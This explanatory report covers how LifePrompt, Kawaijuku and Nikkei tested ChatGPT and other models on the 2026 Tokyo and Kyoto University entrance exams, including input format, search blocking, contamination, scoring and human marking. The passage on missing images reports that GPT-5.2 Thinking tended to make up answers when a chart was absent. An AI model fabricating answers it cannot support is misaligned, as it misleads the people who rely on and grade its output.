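# How LifePrompt tested and graded ChatGPT on the 2026 University of Tokyo and Kyoto University entrance exams

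## The exams, the company and the test in brief

On 27 April 2026 LifePrompt, a Tokyo company that helps businesses adopt artificial intelligence, reported that ChatGPT had scored higher than the top successful applicants in that year's entrance exams for the University of Tokyo and Kyoto University, two of Japan's most prestigious universities. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams* covered the announcement the same day. LifePrompt used GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI, the American company that makes the ChatGPT chatbot, released the model in December 2025.

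### How the two universities admit students

Applicants to either university through the ordinary route sit two exams. The first is the Common Test, a national multiple-choice exam held on 17 and 18 January 2026. About 500,000 people applied to take it, and 813 institutions take part, according to Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects*. Each university sets and marks its own second-stage exam, which candidates answer mostly in writing. Tokyo and Kyoto both held theirs on 25 and 26 February.

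Japan's national universities run an early and a late admissions round, and an applicant may apply to only one university in each. Tokyo and Kyoto both admit in the early round and hold their exams on the same dates, so no human applicant could have taken both second-stage exams in 2026, as ChatGPT did.

When applications far outnumber places, a university can use scores from the Common Test in January to decide who may sit the second-stage exam in February. Kyoto's Faculty of Law makes this cut at about 3.5 applicants per place. The Common Test scores also count toward the final total, at a weight each university chooses. Neither Tokyo nor Kyoto accepts a Common Test score from an earlier year. Comparing a model with the 2026 applicants therefore requires its answers to both the January and February exams.

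First-year students at the University of Tokyo enter one of six streams rather than a department, and spend two years on general studies before moving to a specialised faculty. The university's *令和７(2025)年度 東京大学入学者募集要項* (2024), its guidelines for 2025 applicants, sets out where each stream mainly leads. Humanities I leads to the Faculty of Law, Humanities II to economics, and Humanities III to letters and education. Science I leads to engineering and the physical sciences, Science II to agriculture, pharmacy and the life sciences, and Science III to medicine. Science III had 97 places that year, against 1,108 in Science I, and has a reputation as the hardest course in the country to get into. The university bars anyone who applies to more than one stream.

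All three science streams sit the same papers, and so do all three humanities streams. What separates Science III from Science I is the competition for places, since the questions are identical. This is why the news reports give a model just two Tokyo totals, one for science and one for humanities, which a reader can then hold against the top passing score of any stream in that group. (A top passing score is the highest total among the people a stream admitted, and the university publishes it.)

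The second-stage papers carry 440 points in either group, but the subjects and their weights differ.

| Second-stage subject at Tokyo | Humanities I–III | Science I–III |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 120 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 120 |
| Geography and history (two subjects) | 120 | – |
| Science (two subjects) | – | 120 |
| Foreign language | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 440 | 440 |

The University of Tokyo scales the multiple-choice Common Test down to 110 points and adds it to the 440 points from its own papers. The Common Test therefore makes up a fifth of the 550-point total.

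Candidates in the humanities streams pick two subjects from Japanese history, world history and geography, while those in the science streams pick two from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. Most applicants take English as their foreign language, though the university also offers German, French and Chinese. The marks reported in the press are for world history, Japanese history, physics and chemistry, so these were presumably the options that counted towards the models' totals.

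The guidelines explain what the papers are meant to test, which affects how they can be marked. The Japanese exam covers modern Japanese, classical Japanese and classical Chinese, even for science applicants. Its answers are in principle all written, and every year's paper includes a question that calls for a longer piece of prose. The university sets essay questions in history and geography because it wants candidates to connect facts and argue from them. In mathematics, candidates must set out their reasoning so that another person can follow it, as well as reach the correct result. Some English questions use a machine-read answer sheet, but a person has to read nearly all the other answers and decide how many of the available points each one deserves.

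Kyoto selects by faculty from the start. Medicine admits by department, while economics, education and integrated human studies run separate humanities and science competitions. Kyoto University's *令和８年度 京都大学 一般選抜 学生募集要項* (2025), the guidelines for the 2026 exams, list a separate points table for each faculty. The Faculty of Law multiplies the January Common Test score, which is out of 950, by 0.3 for a maximum of 285, then adds up to 600 points from the second-stage papers: 200 for the foreign language, 150 each for Japanese and mathematics, and 100 for geography and history. The maximum total is 885. The Faculty of Letters examines the same four subjects but gives mathematics 100 points and the foreign language 150, and its maximum total is 750.

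The same answers can therefore earn a different total at each Kyoto faculty, so there is no single Kyoto score to compare with Tokyo's two. A strong subject helps more at some faculties than at others. The Common Test's share of the total also varies, from about a third in law to about 15 percent in the science competition for integrated human studies.

Admission also doesn't depend entirely on points. Kyoto considers an applicant's school record along with the exam results. Both universities reserve a third day, 27 February, for medical applicants, and Kyoto uses it for interviews. A chatbot has no school record, and none of the reports mentions an interview. Headlines saying that ChatGPT had "passed" meant that its points would have been enough.

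### LifePrompt, Kawaijuku and Nikkei

Satoshi Endo founded LifePrompt in 2023 and runs it. His slides from an October 2025 talk to an education council of the Tokyo metropolitan government, *AI時代の組織の形と身につけていくべき能力* (Endo, 2025), briefly describe the business. LifePrompt builds AI agents, which are programs that carry out office tasks inside tools such as Slack, email and Zoom, and converts companies' internal documents into a form that such agents can use. Endo graduated in engineering from the University of Tokyo in 2021, so he had passed its entrance exam himself.

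LifePrompt began testing AI on entrance exams soon after the company was founded. Endo's slides list the tests under a heading that translates roughly as "entrance exams versus AI", starting with a Common Test trial in July 2023. In January 2025, the Japanese education outlet ReseMom (2025) reported that ChatGPT had scored above 90 percent on that year's Common Test, and described LifePrompt as a firm that consults on AI adoption. The company had started using the University of Tokyo's own exam in 2024. The model it tested that year failed, but a newer one passed in 2025.

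A striking exam result is good publicity for LifePrompt, which sells help with adopting AI. Many Japanese adults have sat the national exam and know what it takes to get into the University of Tokyo, while few managers could say what a score on a research benchmark means. In April, Endo drew a business lesson from the results, telling Kyodo News that companies should adopt AI with their operations 10 to 20 years from now in mind. The slides list his appearances in Nikkei, in Kyodo News and on two television networks among his credentials.

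Instructors from Kawaijuku, rather than LifePrompt, marked the written answers. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026), an article from the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, calls Kawaijuku a major prep school for university entrance exams. Such schools prepare teenagers, and graduates who are trying again, for the exams of particular universities. Kawaijuku's income depends on families who believe that the exams matter and that its teachers understand them. It gains attention from a well-known test that relies on its markers' judgement, but it is hard to say whether that would raise or lower the marks, if it affected them at all.

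The third party is the Nihon Keizai Shimbun, or Nikkei, Japan's leading business newspaper. Most reports present the test as LifePrompt's alone. But Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* (2026), a Korean outlet's summary of Nikkei's 27 April article, describes a joint study by the newspaper, LifePrompt and Kawaijuku. GMT8 Press' *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026) had already named Nikkei and LifePrompt as partners in the trial of the January Common Test. Nikkei thus helped produce the result that it then reported. None of the accounts mentions OpenAI or any other developer taking part.

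### The models and the published record

Asia Business Daily lists three models that took the exams: GPT-5.2 Thinking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. All three scored high enough for a place in Science III, but the headlines were about ChatGPT because GPT-5.2 Thinking also beat the top passing scores throughout both universities. Newer models have since replaced all three.

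The three models were not quite their makers' most advanced, though Asia Business Daily describes them that way. OpenAI's December 2025 announcement, *運用 GPT‑5.2 推動科學與數學進步* (2025), names GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Pro as the company's strongest models for science and mathematics, and LifePrompt tested only the first. Google and Anthropic had both released newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, before the April announcement. The prep-school chain Toshin, a rival of Kawaijuku, gave the Tokyo papers to AI models on the exam days, and its press release, *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る* (2026), names both of these newer models.

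LifePrompt most likely used the older versions because the total score combines January and February points, which must come from the same model to represent a single candidate. GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro had already taken the Common Test for LifePrompt and Nikkei in January. This explanation is an inference, as no published account explains the choice.

The public record of the test consists of news reports. LifePrompt does not appear to have published the instructions it gave the models, their answers or the marks for each question. Nikkei's account seems to be the fullest, and its details have reached readers outside Japan largely through Asia Business Daily. Kyodo News and the Yomiuri Shimbun ran shorter pieces. Japan Forward's *ChatGPT Tops University of Tokyo Entrance Exams* (2026), published in English and Japanese, is also shorter. The reports agree on the Tokyo totals, but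 this is weak confirmation because they all got the figures from the people who ran the test. The January coverage also relied on LifePrompt's figures. For example, bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026) credits Kyodo News, which got them from LifePrompt.

Short reports and translation have also introduced errors. Asia Business Daily says Claude earned full marks in Tokyo's "Department of Physics", but it must mean the physics paper. Japan Forward's article is more misleading because it mentions only the second-stage exams but gives the scores out of 550. The second-stage papers are worth 440 points, so the 550 must include the Common Test. Kyodo News reports that LifePrompt added the two together.

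Other gaps can't be resolved by arithmetic. People outside the project can check that the reported totals exceed the universities' public top passing scores and fit their tables of points, but they can't compare a model's history essay with Kawaijuku's mark scheme to see whether the points were fair. Written answers of that sort account for most of the 440 points at Tokyo.

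## How the questions were given to the models

Kyodo News reported that LifePrompt turned the second-stage questions into image data before feeding them to ChatGPT. Japan Forward describes the same step. Its English text adds that LifePrompt scanned the papers, but its Japanese text mentions only image data, so the company may have scanned printed booklets or saved the pages of a PDF as images. None of the reports explains how LifePrompt gave the models the January Common Test questions.

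### From the exam paper to a typed answer

The tester uploads an image of each page with a written instruction. The model divides the image into small patches, converts each patch into numbers and processes these together with the words of the instruction. It then generates an answer. LifePrompt passed the written answers to Kawaijuku's instructors.

Japanese-language papers are printed in vertical columns, which software often fails to extract correctly from a PDF. For example, when software extracts the text of the 9 February 2026 Japanese paper from Chuo University, a private university in Tokyo, it puts nearly every character on its own line. It also splits the bracketed English word "work" into "w" and "ork". A person could retype the paper, but that would take hours.

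Typed text also leaves out things a candidate can see. The Tokyo Japanese paper asks about underlined phrases, and plain text has no underlining. Its classical Chinese passage has small marks beside the characters that show Japanese readers the reading order. Fractions and exponents need special notation. Someone would have to describe each circuit diagram or molecular structure in words, and would do part of the candidate's work by choosing what to mention.

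A model that receives images has to do all this reading itself, so the test covers more of what the exam demands of people. For these totals, it mainly has to read vertical Japanese, formulas, and the diagrams and graphs in physics and chemistry. Maps probably mattered less, because the reported humanities marks are for history, not geography.

Some earlier testers of AI on Japanese exams made the questions easier for GPT models to read by translating them into English first. They did this with the National Medical Licensing Examination, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's news item *GPT achieves 92.9% accuracy on the National Veterinary Licensing Examination* (2026). None of the reports on LifePrompt's test mentions translation, and images of the original pages would have been in Japanese.

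Models can score higher when they see a question's figures. On a Japanese board exam for radiologists, OpenAI's o3 model got 67 percent right from the text alone and 72 percent when researchers added the images, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. Two of the other models also improved significantly with images, but the rest did not. The experiment measured the effect of adding figures to text, so it doesn't show what a model loses when it has to read the text itself from a picture, as LifePrompt's models did.

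Details can be lost when a model reads a question from an image. Small print blurs if the software shrinks a large image, and a model that misreads an exponent may correctly solve the wrong problem. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) that GPT-5.2 Thinking, working without tools, correctly answered 82.1 percent of questions about charts from scientific papers, compared with 67.0 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI also showed the model labelling the parts of a motherboard in a low-quality photograph. It identified the main regions, but its boxes only sometimes matched their real positions.

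A missing image can do more damage than a blurred one because the model may answer without it. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the model's safety tests, describes a test in which the company removed the images from a set of chart questions. GPT-5.2 Thinking was more likely than earlier models to make up an answer. OpenAI attributed this partly to prompts with strict output rules, such as answering only with an integer, which the model followed even without the chart. Exam questions contain many similar rules. If LifePrompt had lost a page or cropped a diagram, the model might have answered anyway, and the marker would have seen a bad answer without knowing the cause.

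GPT-5.2 Thinking earned full marks on the humanities and science mathematics papers at both universities, so reading errors can't have lowered its mathematics scores. Its low history marks are harder to interpret, since a model can lose points by misreading a question or by writing a weak essay. But Google's model scored 80 percent in Tokyo world history, where GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 25 percent. If both received the same images, as seems likely, the pages were legible. Asia Business Daily also attributes the 25 percent to weak logical connections, not to misunderstanding the question.

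Toshin's rival test gave its models text as well as images, according to *AI Exam Breakthrough* on the careers site AcademicJobs. Its models may therefore have had less text to read from images.

### Why LifePrompt turned off web search

Candidates sit the exams without books or phones, so a fair comparison requires a model to work from what it has already learned, without web search. The more pressing reason to turn search off is that Japanese prep schools, including Kawaijuku, post worked solutions to the Tokyo and Kyoto papers soon after the exams. A model with search could find and reword these, and Kawaijuku's instructors might then have been marking a paraphrase of their own school's answers.

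Search can help even when no one has posted a solution. OpenAI estimated that search roughly halved the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers in ChatGPT that contained an error, from 12.0 percent to 6.1 percent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the model scored 34.5 percent without tools and 45.5 percent with search and Python, a programming language it can use for calculations. Those figures don't separate the effect of search from that of Python. In an entrance exam, search would probably help most in history, where an essay depends on names, dates and the order of events.

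Kyodo News reported in January that LifePrompt had blocked access to search-engine sites and that ChatGPT answered using only stored data. Other outlets broadened the claim as they repeated it. bne IntelliNews reported that LifePrompt had blocked external websites in general, and Digital Watch's *ChatGPT achieves perfect scores in Japan university exams* described a test without any internet access.

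These versions differ in meaning. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so the tester has to be online to use it, but the test depends on whether the model itself could open web pages. A model blocked only from search engines might still be able to open a prep school's site directly. Kyodo's wording is the closest to LifePrompt's own account, and the remark about stored data suggests that the company meant to prevent all browsing.

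All three accounts concern the Common Test. The April reports by Kyodo News, Japan Forward, Asia Business Daily and the Yomiuri (carried by Asia News Network) do not mention a search setting for the second-stage exams. LifePrompt probably kept search blocked, since it was testing the same model in order to add the two sets of marks together, but this is only an inference. The setting matters more for the second stage than for January's Common Test, because the second-stage papers supply 440 of Tokyo's 550 points and solutions were online for most of the two months between the exams and the announcement. Toshin tested its models on the exam days, which left less time for solutions to appear.

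Testers can also check whether a block has worked. When OpenAI let its models browse during a test of laboratory knowledge, it blocked a list of sites, used a classifier to flag signs of cheating in the browsing records, and reviewed every flagged case by hand. The reports don't mention any such check by LifePrompt.

### Whether the models could have seen the questions in training

Researchers call a test contaminated if the model has seen its questions or answers before or during the test. Turning off search prevents contamination during the test. Earlier contamination would have to come from the model's training data, and the dates rule most of that out.

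| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| 17–18 January 2026 | Candidates sit the Common Test |
| 20 January 2026 | LifePrompt's Common Test results appear |
| 25–26 February 2026 | Candidates sit the Tokyo and Kyoto second-stage exams |
| 27 April 2026 | LifePrompt announces the combined totals |

The ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models could not have learned from the exam papers or their solutions in training, because they were released before the papers were published in January and February 2026. OpenAI released its model in December 2025, and Google and Anthropic released theirs in November. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the system card's description of the training data gives the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end, but the cutoff can't be later than the release date.

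This reasoning assumes that nobody leaked the papers. Universities prepare their exams long in advance. Chuo University's Japanese paper carries a typesetting date of 7 July 2025, seven months before candidates saw it and five months before OpenAI released GPT-5.2. If Tokyo and Kyoto keep a similar timetable, their questions existed while OpenAI was still developing the model. But the universities keep their papers secret, and none of the reports suggests a leak.

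It also assumes that LifePrompt used the model as OpenAI released it. Companies sometimes revise a model without changing its name. In the system card, OpenAI notes that its comparison scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. There was little time for a revision to affect the January results, which GMT8 Press relayed two days after the Common Test ended. For the second-stage exams, no report gives the exact version or test date. A revision is unlikely to have added the February questions to the model's knowledge, because such updates usually adjust a model's behaviour and don't teach it months of new material. LifePrompt could remove the doubt by publishing the version and the date.

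The dates don't rule out training on past papers. OpenAI lists publicly available information from the internet among its training data, which presumably includes many years of Tokyo and Kyoto questions with prep schools' solutions. So GPT-5.2 Thinking has probably learned what kinds of questions these exams tend to include and what a good answer looks like.

Human applicants also prepare by working through collections of past papers, often with guidance from a prep school. The exam therefore already allows training on old papers, but not seeing the 2026 questions in advance. A model can train on more papers than an applicant, who has time for perhaps 10 or 20 years of them and will forget some. Satoshi Kurihara, a Keio University professor who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, made a broader argument to Kyodo News that AI and humans shouldn't compete on the same playing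 field because AI can absorb vast amounts of existing data. That is a reason to be careful when comparing the models with applicants, but the score is still genuine.

Examiners usually take the reading passages from published books and articles, or from classical works, so a passage may have been in a model's training data even though the questions about it were new. An applicant who reads widely may also have seen a passage before.

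### What the reports leave out

Several details needed to repeat the test are missing, including some that could have raised the scores and some that could have lowered them.

The prompts could have raised or lowered the models' scores. A model would probably score higher if the prompt explained that markers award points for each element of an answer than if it only asked the model to answer the questions. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 on the telecom part of τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer support, it added a short, generally helpful instruction to boost the model's performance. Giving the model one question at a time would probably also help, because it could then reason about each at length.

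The number of attempts matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If it has a 70 percent chance of solving a problem and the tester keeps the best of three independent attempts, the chance of getting a correct answer rises to 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 percent. Averaging all the attempts would avoid inflating the score this way and would show how much luck was involved. The reports give a single total for each exam, with no range. One attempt seems most likely, because Kawaijuku's instructors had to read every written answer and extra attempts would have meant a lot more marking.

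GPT-5.2 Thinking can also reason for longer or shorter periods, and longer reasoning generally helps on hard problems. Developers using OpenAI's programming interface can choose among five levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI ran most of its published benchmarks at the top level, "xhigh", and warned that ChatGPT's output might differ slightly from that of its research set-up. If LifePrompt used a lower level, its totals understate what the model could do.

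ChatGPT's exam results depend heavily on the version and settings used. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, reported that the free version answered 32 of 46 mathematics questions correctly on South Korea's national university entrance exam in November 2026, while a paid Claude model, Opus 5.5, answered all 46. The timings, settings and use of tools differed, so the result isn't a controlled ranking. Several months earlier, GPT-5.2 Thinking had earned full marks on Tokyo's papers, though that was a different exam.

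Time limits probably mattered less. Tokyo gives science candidates 150 minutes for mathematics, and none of the reports gives the models' times. Unlimited time could only help the models, but they generate text so much faster than people write that they may well have finished within the limit.

Code tools could also have raised the scores. Tokyo's candidates have no calculator, whereas ChatGPT can write and run Python programs to check a calculation or try many cases. This probably made little difference in mathematics. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100 percent without tools on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The AIME requires only final answers, and a program is of limited use in writing the full arguments that Tokyo requires. Python could have helped more with diagrams, perhaps by letting the model enlarge part of an image, and so might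 have added points in physics and chemistry. With Python, GPT-5.2 Thinking's score on the scientific charts rose from 82.1 to 88.7 percent, and OpenAI recommends turning it on for visual tasks.

A model that hasn't seen the answer sheet may not know how long its answers can be. Tokyo's history questions set limits in lines, and the sheet provides 30 characters to a line. Most answers on the Japanese paper have no stated character limit and only have to fit in a box. A picture of the question booklet doesn't show the line length or the box size, so LifePrompt would have had to convert the space into a number of characters and put that in the prompt. Models also count characters unreliably. The Kawaijuku instructors deducted points for some over-long answers, so unclear limits may have lowered the scores. If they let other long answers pass, the models had more room than human candidates.

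The reports also don't explain how the models produced drawings. Mathematics questions sometimes ask for a sketch of a region, and chemistry questions for a molecular structure. A model could describe the figure in words, write code that draws it, or give the structure in a text notation. Markers who automatically gave no points for these answers would have lowered the model's score, while accepting a description would have let it skip drawing, a skill that candidates need. GPT-5.2 Thinking earned full marks in Kyoto chemistry, which regularly asks for structural formulas, so the markers presumably accepted whatever form it used.

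Tokyo's English exam includes about half an hour of listening, but GPT-5.2 Thinking accepts only text and images, not sound. LifePrompt may have supplied a transcript, or left out the listening questions and adjusted the mark, but the reports give only an overall English result of about 90 percent. A transcript would almost certainly have made those questions easier, because the model could reread the words, while candidates had to understand the recording by ear.

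## Scores on the multiple-choice Common Test

Marking the January Common Test requires no judgment, because each answer is a choice or a number that either matches the official key or doesn't. The Common Test scores are therefore the most reliable part of LifePrompt's evidence, though they make up only a fifth of the Tokyo total.

### How the key works

The national exam centre's key gives the correct answer to every question and the points it carries. Obunsha's *2026年共通テスト 小問別正答率* (2026) lists the key for 19 subjects, along with the share of candidates who got each question right. (Obunsha publishes study guides and got the data from the exam centre.)

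In a typical question, the candidate picks one option from a short list for about 3 points. Some questions have extra rules. One on the English reading paper gives 3 points only if all four answers are correct, and 53 percent of candidates earned them. One on the Japanese paper gives 3 points for each of two correct answers. In a statistics question, one answer counts only if the answer before it is also right. A simple program could apply all of these rules.

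Mathematics is only partly multiple-choice. For many questions, candidates work out a number and enter it one digit per box, which makes guessing nearly useless. The last part of the first question in Mathematics I and A had three boxes, so a random guess would be right about one time in a thousand. Only 2.68 percent of candidates got it right, the lowest share for any question in the 19 subjects. GPT-5.2 Thinking earned full marks in mathematics, so it must have solved this question.

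### What the models scored

LifePrompt and Nikkei gave the models 15 of the exam's 21 subjects, with search blocked. GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 96.9 and Gemini 3 Pro 91.4. GMT8 Press explains that the averages put every subject on a 100-point scale, so Japanese, worth 200 points in the real exam, counts the same as physics. Kyodo News rounded GPT-5.2 Thinking's average to 97 percent.

GPT-5.2 Thinking earned full marks in nine subjects. Bernama's *ChatGPT Gets Full Marks In 9 Japan Unified University Entrance Exam Subjects* (2026), a longer version of Kyodo's report, names only mathematics, chemistry, informatics, and politics and economy. If "mathematics" means both of the main mathematics papers, these make up five of the nine. Physics and biology are likely candidates for the rest, because Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions* (2026), which summarizes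 Nikkei's findings, lists them with mathematics and chemistry as the models' strongest subjects.

The averages also give a rough idea of the other six scores. An average of 96.9 over 15 subjects means that the model lost about 46 points out of 1,500. It lost none in nine subjects and 10 in Japanese, its worst. It therefore lost about 36 points across the remaining five, an average of about 7 each, and scored at least 90 in all of them.

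The 90 percent score in Japanese was strong, but it got a lot of attention as a weakness. Endo told Kyodo News that the model still seemed unable to organise information written in Japanese adequately. There is little evidence for this. On the real paper, 90 percent is 180 points out of 200, and most of the comprehension questions carry between 5 and 8 points, so the model could have lost all 20 points on three or four questions. The paper also includes classical Japanese and classical Chinese, and none of the reports specifies where the errors were. Other subjects were also tested in Japanese, often with long passages, and the model scored at least 90 percent in all of them.

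Geography was the other weak subject. According to Bursa, the models read graphs and regular geometric shapes correctly but lost points on questions about world maps. This fits the idea that irregular images are harder for them than standard diagrams. Knowing the number of questions involved would help, since two or three wrong answers could make a subject look weak.

None of the reports explains how LifePrompt handled English listening, which carries half of the English marks and poses the same problem as the listening questions in Tokyo's own exam. LifePrompt can't have given the model zero for listening, because the model's English score would then have been 50 percent at most, far below its score in Japanese. The company must have left the listening paper out or supplied the material another way, most likely as a transcript. Human candidates found listening harder than reading, averaging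 54.65 out of 100 in 2026, compared with 62.81 for reading.

Gemini's average was 5.5 points lower. Each paper has roughly 30 marked answers, so the gap is about 25 more wrong answers across the 15 subjects. That is probably too many to be due to chance, even if each model made only one attempt. The January reports give no score for Claude, although its April total presumably includes a Common Test score.

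### How human candidates did

Models and candidates are marked with the same answer key, so their scores are in the same units. Takami, Sekine and Miyao (2025) relied on this when they built a benchmark for language models from questions in the Center Test, the predecessor of the Common Test. Their dataset includes students' average scores so that researchers can compare models with people directly.

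Nikkei estimated that human candidates averaged 58.1 on the 15 subjects. It had to estimate because it published on 20 January, a day before the exam centre released its first averages. Those averages were provisional, and the one for informatics fell from 59.76 in Obunsha's report on the interim figures to 56.59 in the final figures of 5 February.

Based on the final figures, the overall average was slightly below Nikkei's estimate. Obunsha's *2026年共通テスト ビジュアルデータ分析* (2026) calculates an average of 56.6 percent over a standard set of seven subjects, weighted by the number of people who took each paper, down from 59.5 percent a year earlier. The table gives Obunsha's figures for some of the main papers, with Japanese converted to a percentage. The "top band" column gives the lowest score in the highest of the exam centre's nine bands, which holds roughly the top 4 percent of candidates.

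| Paper | 2025 average | 2026 average | Top band starts at | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 63.3 | 58.2 | 85.5 | 90 |
| Mathematics I and A | 53.5 | 47.2 | 82 | 100 |
| Mathematics II, B and C | 51.6 | 54.5 | 92 | 100 |
| Physics | 59.0 | 45.6 | 81 | not reported |
| Chemistry | 45.3 | 56.9 | 94 | 100 |
| Informatics | 69.3 | 56.6 | 85 | 100 |
| Politics and economy | 62.7 | 63.6 | 91 | 100 |
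| Geography | 57.5 | 61.9 | 86 | not reported |
| English reading | 57.7 | 62.8 | 97 | not reported |
| English listening | 61.3 | 54.7 | 87 | not reported |

(The table assumes that full marks in mathematics covers both papers.)

GPT-5.2 Thinking's score in its worst subject would still have put it in the top band. The exam was hard that year, with the lowest physics average on record and sharp falls in the Japanese and informatics averages. An easier exam therefore can't explain the model's improvement on the previous year's 91 percent in the subjects that Humanities I applicants typically take.

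A paper that is hard for people may not be hard for a model, though. Obunsha notes that the informatics paper had more text and figures than the year before, and suggests that some candidates ran out of time, but reading speed is hardly a problem for a language model. Physics was difficult because many of its questions were unlike those in textbooks, so memorised methods helped less. A reported physics score would therefore be more informative than the full marks in informatics.

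The national average is a low standard for comparison with University of Tokyo applicants because it covers everyone who took each paper, including people applying to much less selective universities. Kyodo News therefore also gave a score for the subjects that applicants to Humanities I typically take, and GPT-5.2 Thinking got 97 percent on those. Kyodo's report doesn't list them. Applicants to national universities usually take eight subjects, which for the humanities would mean Japanese, English, two mathematics papers, two subjects from geography, history and civics, one in science, and informatics, worth 1,000 points in total. If LifePrompt added the points in the usual way, the model lost about 30, including 20 in Japanese.

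Kyodo compared the 97 percent with 89 percent, the Common Test score at which Kawaijuku estimated that an applicant would have a 50 percent chance of admission to Humanities I in 2026. The 89 percent is not the average score of Humanities I applicants. It is not a pass mark either, as some applicants with lower scores would get in because the second-stage exam counts for four times as much as the Common Test. Kawaijuku made the estimate five weeks before that exam.

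So the model scored eight percentage points above the level at which a strong human applicant has an even chance of passing. When the University of Tokyo scales the Common Test down to 110 points, that lead shrinks to only about 9 points out of 550, which a candidate could make up with one good answer on the second-stage mathematics exam.

### What the key can't measure

LifePrompt hasn't published the models' answers, so outsiders can't recompute the scores, although the questions, answer key and point values are public and applying them takes no training. The next best check is to give GPT-5.2 Thinking the same papers with search turned off. The result might differ by a few points because of the prompt or chance, but a score of 80 would suggest that something had gone wrong in one of the two tests.

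A correct choice also reveals little about how the model reached it, since a candidate who understands a passage gets the same points as one who eliminates the wrong options by their style. The questions still aren't trivial. The education ministry's rules for the 2026 test require it to assess thinking, judgement and expression as well as knowledge, and Obunsha found that the history papers depended more on interpreting sources than on remembering terms and dates. But candidates can't express much by filling in a box. They may have to choose between arguments, but they don't write their own until the second-stage papers.

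The test also stops separating strong candidates near full marks. About 4 percent of candidates scored 97 or more on the English reading paper. One question can account for the difference between 97 and 100 in a subject, so a candidate with a perfect score may have made only one fewer careless mistake than a candidate with 97. If two models both score 100 in chemistry, one may still be far better at chemistry than the other, but the exam has no harder questions that would show the difference.

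Many AI tests have this problem. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, note that leading models exceed 90 percent on popular benchmarks, which limits what those benchmarks can measure. They wrote Humanity's Last Exam to be much harder. The Common Test has a different purpose. The ministry's rules describe it as a measure of basic high school attainment, and it has to distinguish among nearly half a million teenagers, most of whom score far below the top.

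World history is probably the best example of how much a multiple-choice test can miss. It was probably among the 15 subjects GPT-5.2 Thinking took in January. If so, the model scored at least 90 percent on it, because its lowest score was in Japanese. In February, it scored 25 percent on Tokyo's written world history exam.

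## How Kawaijuku instructors marked the written answers

Most of the February answers have no official key, so their marks depend on the judgement of Kawaijuku's instructors. Each news report covers the marking in a sentence or two. To judge the marks, a reader needs to know what such markers do, what material they had, and what the published results imply.

### How partial credit works

In mathematics, a written answer earns points for its argument as well as its result. In a well-known Tokyo question from 2003, candidates had to prove that π is greater than 3.05. One solution uses a regular 12-sided polygon inscribed in a circle of radius 1. The polygon's perimeter, 6(√6 − √2), is shorter than the circle's circumference, 2π, so π must be greater than 3(√6 − √2). Since √6 is more than 2.44 and √2 is less than 1.42, π must be greater than 3 × 1.02, or 3.06.

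The question already states the conclusion, so only the steps can earn points. Suppose the question is worth 20. A candidate who draws a hexagon has the right idea, but the hexagon's perimeter is 6, which proves only that π is greater than 3. A marker might give 6 points for the idea. Another candidate draws 12 sides but rounds √6 up to 2.45 and √2 down to 1.41. This gives 3.12, which looks even better, but rounding in those directions makes the difference larger than it really is, so the proof fails at its last step. The marker has to notice the error and decide whether it costs 2 points or 8. (These point values are invented, as Tokyo doesn't publish its own.)

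One question on the 2026 science paper asked candidates to sketch a figure on the plane. When Toshin tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the paper, the model reached the formulas but couldn't draw the figure. A marker would normally award such an answer the points for the derivation but not the sketch. GPT-5.2 Thinking earned all 120 points on the same paper in LifePrompt's test, so Kawaijuku's instructors must have accepted its answer to this question in some form.

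History essays also earn partial credit, but markers have more room to disagree. Nagoya University's *世界史 出題の意図* (2025), which gives the aims and sample answers for its world history exam, includes a short answer on the murder of Julius Caesar. In this answer, Caesar won the power struggle within the First Triumvirate, became dictator for life, and then ignored the Senate and ruled alone. Conservative senators who wanted to protect the republic therefore saw him as a danger and killed him.

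A marker could divide that answer into four elements worth a point each. A candidate might write that Rome was a republic with a Senate, that Caesar was dictator for life, and that senators killed him. These statements are all true, but they don't explain why his dictatorship led to his death. A marker who counts facts might give the answer 3 points out of 4, while one who looks for the causal link might give it 1.

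Tokyo's essays are much longer, which leaves more room for this kind of disagreement. The university's *「地理歴史（世界史）」の出題の意図*, its statement of aims for an earlier world history paper, describes a question based on a 1964 speech by U Thant, then Secretary-General of the United Nations. Candidates received four terms as a guide and had to describe specific difficulties that newly independent countries in Asia and Africa faced in the 1960s. In another part, they had to explain how the economic divide between rich and poor countries had arisen and what people had done about it. An accurate essay on the independence movements of the 1940s would have earned little because it covered the wrong period.

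In the 2026 Japanese history paper, candidates had to read historical sources and write about the period they came from. Toshin's staff said that a good answer restates the sources in historians' terms, but that the models tended only to summarise them. When an answer paraphrases a source without naming the institution or policy involved, the marker has to decide whether the paraphrase is close enough.

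Japan planned to include written questions in the Common Test from the start but dropped the idea. Two of the reasons were that marking would have taken too long and would have been hard to do fairly, according to the University of Electro-Communications' profile of Masaki Uto's laboratory, which studies automated marking.

### What the universities publish

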